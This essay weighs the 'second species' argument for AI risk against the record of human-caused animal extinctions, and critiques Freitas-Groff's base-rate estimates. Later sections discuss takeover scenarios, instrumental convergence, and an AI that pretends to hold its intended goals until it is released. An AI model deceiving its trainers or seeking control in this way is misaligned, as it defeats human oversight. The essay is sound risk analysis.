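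Social life may also have shaped the mind. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, propose that early foragers, by cooperating with unrelated people and moving between camps, created the conditions in which the abilities behind culture evolved. If so, it makes little sense to ask how much of human success is due to intelligence and how much to culture, since each helped produce the other.

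### Rats, cats and snakes

Animals can wipe out other species without unusual intelligence. *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) links the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species to mammalian predators that people had introduced to new places. These species make up 58% of modern extinctions in those groups. The predators threaten another 596 species.

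Rodents contributed to 75 of the extinctions, including 52 of birds, according to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*. Cats contributed to 63, about a quarter of all modern bird, mammal and reptile extinctions, the researchers write in The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*. Some of these extinctions may have had more than one cause, so the figures don't show how many species rodents or cats wiped out alone. *A Global Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Methods Used to Evaluate Predation* cites a stricter count, limited to island species that cats are known to have eaten, in which nine are extinct or extinct in the wild. That count probably misses many species, because few people recorded what cats were eating before the prey disappeared.

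Introduced predators are so destructive mainly because their prey have never met anything like them. Island species make up 81% of the threatened species at risk from these predators, and many evolved without similar enemies and lack suitable defences. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* names a snake, the brown tree snake on Guam, alongside rats and cats as one of the worst introduced predators of birds. It also describes how pigs in Hawaii alter the habitat in ways that help introduced mosquitoes spread. These mosquitoes infect native birds with malaria, which is caused by a parasite that has no brain.

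Australia is the main disputed case. It has lost at least 40 mammal species since Europeans colonised it in 1788, more than 35% of the world's modern mammal extinctions. In 2025, Wallach and Lundgren argued that there was no compelling evidence that cats and foxes caused these extinctions, partly because many local populations seemed to disappear before the predators arrived. Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, reanalysed the same records and found that the last sightings came on average 41 years after cats arrived and 4 years after foxes did, though the uncertainty interval for foxes includes zero.

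Settlers and livestock were spreading across Australia in the same period as cats, so a last sighting after cats arrived does not prove that cats were responsible. Attempts to return native mammals to places they had disappeared from provide stronger evidence. Woinarski and colleagues report that reintroductions of vulnerable species are likely to succeed where managers exclude or greatly reduce cats and foxes, and fail where they do not. Doherty is also a co-author of this paper, so the two papers are not independent.

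People are still ultimately responsible for most of these losses, because they brought the predators across the sea. Human capability explains how cats reached so many islands, but not why they were so deadly there. A person with no intention of harming birds could cause an extinction by letting a few rats ashore.

### The Neanderthals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by AI Impacts, asks why neither chimpanzees nor Neanderthals "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answers that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. But Neanderthals were much closer to modern humans in capability than chimpanzees are. Neanderthals made tools, used fire and had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their range.

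Modern humans may have had better technology, wider social networks or simply greater numbers. Neanderthals may also have suffered from inbreeding in small, scattered groups, abrupt changes in climate or new diseases. More than one of these explanations could be true, and researchers have not settled how much each contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

A small advantage would have been enough for modern humans to displace the Neanderthals. If two equally large populations compete for the same food and one grows 5% faster per generation, it will be about a hundred times larger than the other after 95 generations, or some 2,400 years. Warmer clothing could provide that 5% as easily as greater intelligence, so the disappearance of the Neanderthals is weak evidence that they were less intelligent.

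Neanderthals also did not vanish completely. They had children with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA. Modern humans therefore absorbed some Neanderthals, which was never possible with mammoths or moa, instead of simply outcompeting them.

### Which form of the claim survives

Individual intelligence was not the primary cause of the displacement. It may well have been necessary, but people had it for a very long time before most of the losses, and even clever, well-equipped people can starve without the right knowledge passed down from earlier generations.

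A broader claim is that any sudden new capability can devastate an ecosystem that has no defence against it, whether or not it involves intelligence. The record of introduced predators strongly supports this. But these predators threaten comparatively few species on most continents, where many native animals evolved alongside similar hunters. The claim therefore does not easily explain why humans have kept displacing animals that had lived with them for thousands of years. African elephants, for example, survived long exposure to human hunters before ivory hunters with guns killed most of them.

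The best-supported version of this explanation is that humans displaced other animals through collective capability, meaning the knowledge and tools that groups build up over generations and use together. This also explains why the losses continued. When cats are introduced to an island, the prey that survive have some chance to adapt to them. People, however, become a new kind of predator each time they invent a new way to hunt. Whales, for example, had been hunted for centuries before the exploding harpoon was introduced. Pinker's point about the slow pace of evolution therefore applies best to human groups, because their methods can improve long after any one inventor has died.

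Collective capability explains why people could displace so many animals, but not how they used that capability in each place. Chimpanzees are more common in the parts of western equatorial Africa where eating them is taboo, even though hunters there are no less capable than their neighbours.

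## What base rate the record gives

Several writers on AI risk cite what humans have done to animals as a warning about what more capable machines could do to people. Richard Ngo called this the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). The second species is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do. The base rate for this warning is how often weaker species have lost out, which ranges from well under 1% to more than 80% depending on what we count.

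### The second species argument

AI Impacts sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If a "species" with even greater cognitive abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control of the future, which will lose most of its value.
3. AI will become that species.

In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this worry the "gorilla problem". He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people decide.

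Ngo's own version relies less on animals. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals. By default, those goals will conflict with what people want, because human desires are complex and existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Humanity could then become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

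In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic", but often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk.

Some people who expect AI to succeed humans don't reason from ecology. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, reports seven chains of reasoning from six speakers that end with AI as a successor species. In these chains, AI matches human abilities, people stop contributing anything necessary, and AI takes over the dominant role. Only one speaker argued that evolutionary competition would lead AI to displace people.

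The animal record is evidence about whether weaker species usually lose out to a far more capable one, but not about whether people will build an AI far more capable than humans or what goals it would have.

### How Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of extinction

Freitas-Groff starts with the share of animals that died out, or that he projects will die out, because of humans. As far as he knows, other intelligent species have caused no extinctions, so he averages over them by dividing this share by 8, the number of living great ape species including humans, or by 450, the number of primate species. When he counts genera instead, he divides by 4 or 72.

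| Animals lost | To humans | To the average great ape | To the average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Suppose someone picks one of the eight great apes at random and asks what share of megafauna died out because of it. The answer is 50% for humans and zero for the other seven, so the average is 6.25%. The calculation has two parts:

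expected loss = chance that the newcomer is like humans × loss that humans caused

The chance is 1 in 8 in the great ape version and 1 in 450 in the primate version. Neither number comes from evidence about AI. A forecaster who gave advanced AI a 1 in 2 chance of dominating people as people dominate animals would get 25%.

Dividing by 8 is a reasonable way to allow for doubt about whether greater intelligence leads to dominance, since chimpanzees do not dominate the animals around them. Dividing by 450 is harder to defend, because the second species argument is about a newcomer more powerful than every existing species, and few primates fit that description. Freitas-Groff also acknowledges that humans, the exception among apes, are probably the most intelligent species, which could mean that the averages understate the threat from AI.

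He adds three figures for mammals that people have introduced to new places, because these animals have capabilities that the local species have never faced. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect. He estimates that the average invasive mammal eventually wipes out about 0.31% of species. Two more genus-level versions of the mammal projection bring his list to 17 figures.

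The unweighted average of the 17 figures is about 12%, and more than four fifths of that comes from the four undivided figures for humans. Freitas-Groff instead gives less weight to figures that largely duplicate each other.

Freitas-Groff also adjusts for time, because humans took tens of thousands of years to cause most of these losses. If AI worked at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions like those humans have caused in its first 50 years. If its impact depended on how much computation it performed, 50 years could be enough for it to have as much impact as humans have had so far. He gives weight to both possibilities.

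His estimates for the first 50 years after superhuman AI arrives range from 0% to 67%, with an arithmetic mean of 6.7% and a geometric mean of 0.5%. A more detailed section of the same document gives these means as 8.2% and 0.9%, so the exact figures deserve little confidence.

### Why the two means differ so much

Very small figures pull a geometric mean down sharply, as in the Living Planet Index, while an arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest figures. Freitas-Groff calculates the geometric mean from odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 6.25% chance is odds of about 0.067.

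For the three megafauna species figures in the table, the arithmetic mean is:

(50% + 6.25% + 0.11%) ÷ 3 = 19%

The geometric mean multiplies the three odds and takes the cube root:

∛(1 × 0.067 × 0.0011) = 0.042

Odds of 0.042 correspond to a 4% chance, about a fifth of the arithmetic mean. If there were 4,500 primate species instead of 450, the arithmetic mean would still be 19%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 2%. It is strange that the estimated danger from AI could halve because there were more primate species. A single zero would also make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest figure.

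The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the figures is right but we don't know which. Someone who thinks the three are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 19%. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several forecasters' estimates of the same quantity. Freitas-Groff's figures differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what AI resembles, so 6.7% is the better summary of his list. It may still be a poor estimate of the risk, because it depends on which figures he included and how he weighted them.

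The animal comparison is also only one of his reference classes. The others include asteroids and other known extinction threats, past inventions, defective products, current AI systems, and governments and corporations. Together, they put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Only the loss of megafauna to humans gives a percentage in the middle or upper double digits.

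### The share of resources captured

Freitas-Groff repeats the exercise for resources, asking what share a newly capable species takes. His figures for humans include:

- 50% of land now, or 100% if past growth continues
- 4% of animal biomass, counting humans and their domesticated animals
- 0.016% of all biomass, including plants
- a 69% average decline in wildlife populations since 1970

He also divides all of these by the numbers of ape and primate species and genera. The arithmetic mean is 12% in the long run. He halves it to 6% for the first 50 years because he gives equal weight to an AI that works at a biological pace and one that works at a computer's pace. The geometric mean for 50 years is 0.014%.

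These inputs measure very different things. The 69% comes from the Living Planet Index and is not a share of anything humans took. The 0.016% is tiny because most living matter is plants. Humans and livestock make up about 95% of mammal weight, so the same measure for mammals alone would be almost 6,000 times larger. The projection to 100% of land is also doubtful, because the growth of intensively used land levelled off around the mid-20th century.

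Across all his reference classes, Freitas-Groff was surprised that AI control over resources, with averages of 16% to 26%, looked much more likely than human extinction. The gap comes from governments, corporations, past inventions and forecasts of automation. His animal figures show almost no gap, with 50-year means of 6.7% for extinction and 6.0% for resources.

The ecological record shows a large gap between extinction and the loss of resources when we compare the same animals on both outcomes. Freitas-Groff's figures obscure this gap because his extinction list includes the groups of animals that died out most often, while his resource list includes comparisons with all living matter.

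### A table of candidate base rates

The measures in the record that come closest to a base rate are frequencies, which show how many species or populations suffered a given outcome.

| Outcome | Since | Share affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-eaters of a tonne or more that died out | Late Quaternary | 81% | Svenning and colleagues |
| Mammals above 44 kg that died out | About 50,000 years ago | 50% | Barnosky |
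| Mammals of all sizes that died out | 126,000 years ago | 6% | Andermann and colleagues |
| Marine mammals that died out | 1850s | 2% | Nautilus |
| Red List species extinct, or extinct in the wild | 1500 | 0.6% | Wiens and Saban |
| Mammals that lost at least 80% of their range, from a sample of 177 | Probably 1900 | Just under 50% | Dirzo and colleagues |
| Monitored vertebrate populations that shrank | 1970 | 50% | Ritchie |

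Other measures are amounts, which show how much a whole group lost or how much humans took.

| Quantity | Since | Amount lost or taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of wild land mammals | Before the great extinctions | 83% to 97% | Our World in Data, Manzano and colleagues |
| Weight of wild land mammals | 1850 | 60% | *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* |
| Weight of wild marine mammals | 1850 | 70% | *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* |
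| Birds in the United States and Canada | 1970 | 29% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Land used for farming | Start of farming | 48% | Matej and colleagues |
| Yearly plant growth | Start of farming | 19% to 25% | Matej and colleagues, Krausmann and colleagues |

The 60% fall in the total weight of wild land mammals could serve as an estimate of how much a weaker group loses on average, which is how Freitas-Groff uses his resource figures. It does not give the probability of any outcome for a single species, because African elephants alone account for more than half of the fall.

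### How the answer depends on what we count

The base rate depends most on which outcome is counted. Only 2% of marine mammal species died out, but the group's total weight fell by 70%. Whether that counts as a catastrophe for the weaker side depends on the definition. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "existential risk" should mainly mean human extinction, since most of the debate is about that. It contrasts this with the philosopher Toby Ord's broader definition, which also covers the permanent collapse of civilisation and dystopias from which humanity could never recover. The gorillas' situation would not count as a catastrophe under the narrow definition, but a permanent human equivalent might well count under the broad one.

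The base rate depends on whether mammals are weighted by species or by mass. About 6% of mammal species have died out, but the total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by at least 83%. Applying either figure to people requires a judgment about which animals people resemble. Humans are large and breed slowly, like the animals that fared worst, but they are also numerous, widespread and able to eat many kinds of food, like the rats and deer that spread alongside them.

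Counting only the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared would raise the rate to 100%, because none of them still exists. But researchers have not established that *Homo sapiens* caused all of those extinctions, so this is a poor base rate for displacement.

The choice of which species count as powerful matters because it sets the number we divide by. Using only humans and the largest plant-eaters, the extinction rate is 81%. Using all primates and the Red List, it is 0.6% divided by 450, or about 0.001%. The two rates differ by a factor of about 60,000, even though they come from the same history.

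The most defensible approach is probably to count all the loss that humans caused, without dividing it, and to estimate separately how likely AI is to dominate people in the same way. On the record, a typical mammal species then has about a 6% chance of extinction and a large one about 50%, and many of the survivors lose much of their numbers or territory. The record provides very little information about how likely AI is to dominate people.

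### One dominant species and many linked outcomes

Humans are the only dominant species among the thousands in the record. A larger sample of mammals therefore gives a better estimate of what humans did, but not of what another dominant species would do. In the same way, testing 6,000 pupils from one school shows a lot about that school, but not how much schools differ from each other.

The outcomes for different species are also linked, because one extinction can lead to others and one cleared forest can affect hundreds of species. For equally correlated outcomes, a standard formula gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

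effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of species and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 1,000 species and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of independent cases is about 10. Adding another 9,000 species would hardly change it. The real correlation is unknown, but the example shows why a count of thousands of species can give false confidence.

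Humans reached different places in different ways, which provides some useful variation. Freitas-Groff reports that 62% to 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. He estimates that sudden arrival raised the risk four to six times, and he compares it to a fast AI takeoff, in which AI capabilities would grow too quickly for people to adapt. The comparison is suggestive, but African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt by evolving, while even a slow takeoff would give people only decades to adapt by changing their laws and technology.

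The process is also unfinished, and a base rate taken today counts every mammal species that is now threatened as a survivor. The total loss would stay at 6% if conservation saved all of these species, and would rise to about 30% if they all died out.

Counting only living species creates the opposite problem. All seven living species of nonhuman great apes have survived alongside humans, but this is true by definition, because an extinct species would not be on the list. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that close relatives of a dominant species are safe.

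### Would AI compete with people?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that the animal record does not apply to AI. They pointed out that less intelligent species have also wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

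This is a good objection to the claim that the cleverer species always wins, but it isn't reassuring. If plants could cause a mass extinction, a newcomer does not need to outwit other species or want to harm them to wipe them out. Richards and colleagues also say they know of no species apart from humans that has wiped out a less intelligent one. Introduced cats are probably an exception, although people brought them to the places where they did the damage.

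One species can wipe out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. Richards and colleagues' main argument is that none of these applies to AI as it stands, because people supply its energy, chips and buildings, it cannot physically hunt people, and people control how much it affects the climate.

They accept that this could change if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making were all fully automated. A superintelligent AI might then decide that people were superfluous or a drain on resources. But they expect this to take a long time, partly because robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and they think each step would give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues consider this "checkpoints" argument one of the three most popular with critics of existential risk, and note that academic work has rarely examined such arguments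 rigorously.

Checkpoints distinguish this case from the animal record, because people can foresee a threat and pass laws against it, as moa could not. But in the talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent could also anticipate threats and plan around them, and would do so much better than people. Companies and governments may also automate production for their own reasons, so people could pass each checkpoint willingly.

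Swoboda and colleagues summarise the usual reason to expect competition, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Whatever final goal an AI has, it can usually achieve more of it with more resources, and it can't achieve any of it if someone shuts it down. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that the effort required matters too. Taking over the universe would in principle help her find romance, she writes, but it would be so expensive and difficult that it isn't worth considering. An AI might find a takeover easier than she would, but nobody knows whether it would be easy enough to be the best plan.

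### Different needs, dependence and indifference

AI does not eat meat, catch diseases from animals or need farmland for food, so its goals might differ from people's. Freitas-Groff replies to this objection that hunting, disease and overharvesting are all examples of a species expanding without regard to its neighbours. An AI could expand its use of electricity, land or minerals in the same way.

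That reply is reasonable for habitat loss but weaker for hunting. Hunters probably killed many of the megafauna because large animals provided a lot of meat, and AI would have no such reason to kill people. Losses from land use are therefore a better comparison, and so far they have ended in extinction less often. A forecaster who expects AI to take resources without hunting people should probably give the 50% loss of megafauna less weight.

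Cooperation between species is common as well. Bees pollinate crops, and gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves catch rodents among their herds. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI would try to preserve humans because it would recognise that it depends on them, much as humans depend on plants for oxygen.

But the comparison with plants also shows that this protection is limited. Although people have always depended on plants, the living weight of the world's land vegetation has fallen by about half since farming began. People don't need all of it, and they replaced many wild plants with crops that suited them better. Cattle are numerous because they are useful to humans, but they have no control over their lives. Dependence is therefore a good reason to expect some people to survive, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep their freedom or their share of resources.

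Because most species barely affect each other, counting every pair that has ever met would give a misleadingly low base rate of extinction for a newcomer that uses a large share of the planet's resources. Land insects have declined even though people ignore most insects.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) uses this kind of indifference as its model, comparing how a vastly superior AI would regard people to how people regard ants. It predicts that people will gradually become obsolete rather than die in an attack. Its numbers are much less persuasive. It supposes an AI with the equivalent of an IQ above 1,000 and a million times human problem-solving capacity, which would leave humans with 0.0001% of the total. IQ ranks people relative to other people, so a score of 1,000 has no clear meaning, and the 0.0001% only restates the assumed factor of a million.

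### Humans design AI

People build and train AI, whereas no animal designed humans. Carlsmith gives this as one reason the comparison with arriving aliens proves little, since "we get to build the aliens in question". Freitas-Groff accepts that this difference could make his estimates too high. The closest case in the record is domestication. No domesticated species has displaced its breeders, but none was more capable than they were.

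How much design helps depends on whether training gives AI the goals that people intend. Grace thinks it might come close enough. She compares human values with faces. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but an AI trained on many photographs almost never does. Similarly, people who try to list human values might forget an important one, but an AI trained on many examples might learn it. She also argues that an AI with slightly different values need not be a disaster, since people's values differ too.

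She acknowledges an important limit to her comparison. A system that only makes pictures has no reason to mislead its trainers, but an AI that understood its situation could pretend to have the intended goals until people released it. Its real goals could then be almost anything. The animal record can't show how likely this is, because no species has ever trained its successor.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that if general intelligence is bad for the survival of the species that has it, even a well-aligned superintelligence could create existential risks, because it could change its environment in ways whose consequences it could not predict. Humans have displaced wildlife through many accidents of this kind, such as when rats escaped from ships onto islands, but these mostly harmed other species. Humans are more numerous than ever, so the record is poor evidence that intelligence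 destroys the species that has it.

### Individuals, civilisations and corporations

If humans displaced animals through collective capability, AI would have to surpass human civilisation, not just one person, to be in a similar position. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years. There is no reason to expect an AI slightly smarter than one person to do better than all of them combined. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, adds that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into other limits, such as energy and hardware production.

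Both points reduce the chance that a single, slightly superhuman AI would dominate people, but they apply less well to large numbers of AIs working together. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing accumulated knowledge and at coordinating. But AIs might not own property, have legal rights or be trusted, and people could limit their power by denying them these advantages, which animals could never do to humans.

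Grace also tests the argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals such as revenue, can do things far beyond any individual, and do not fully share human values. The same reasoning would suggest that they will take control of the future from people, yet few people consider them an existential threat. Grace accepts that corporations may differ because they consist of people, who can restrain them, but says anyone making the argument about AI must then explain why similar restraints would fail.

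Freitas-Groff includes governments and corporations as a separate reference class because he considers a large group of people in some sense more intelligent than any one of its members. He estimates that these organisations control about 20% of resources on average. They are an example of a more capable entity taking a large share of resources while the weaker side survives, but people still run them, whereas animals have no such control over humans.
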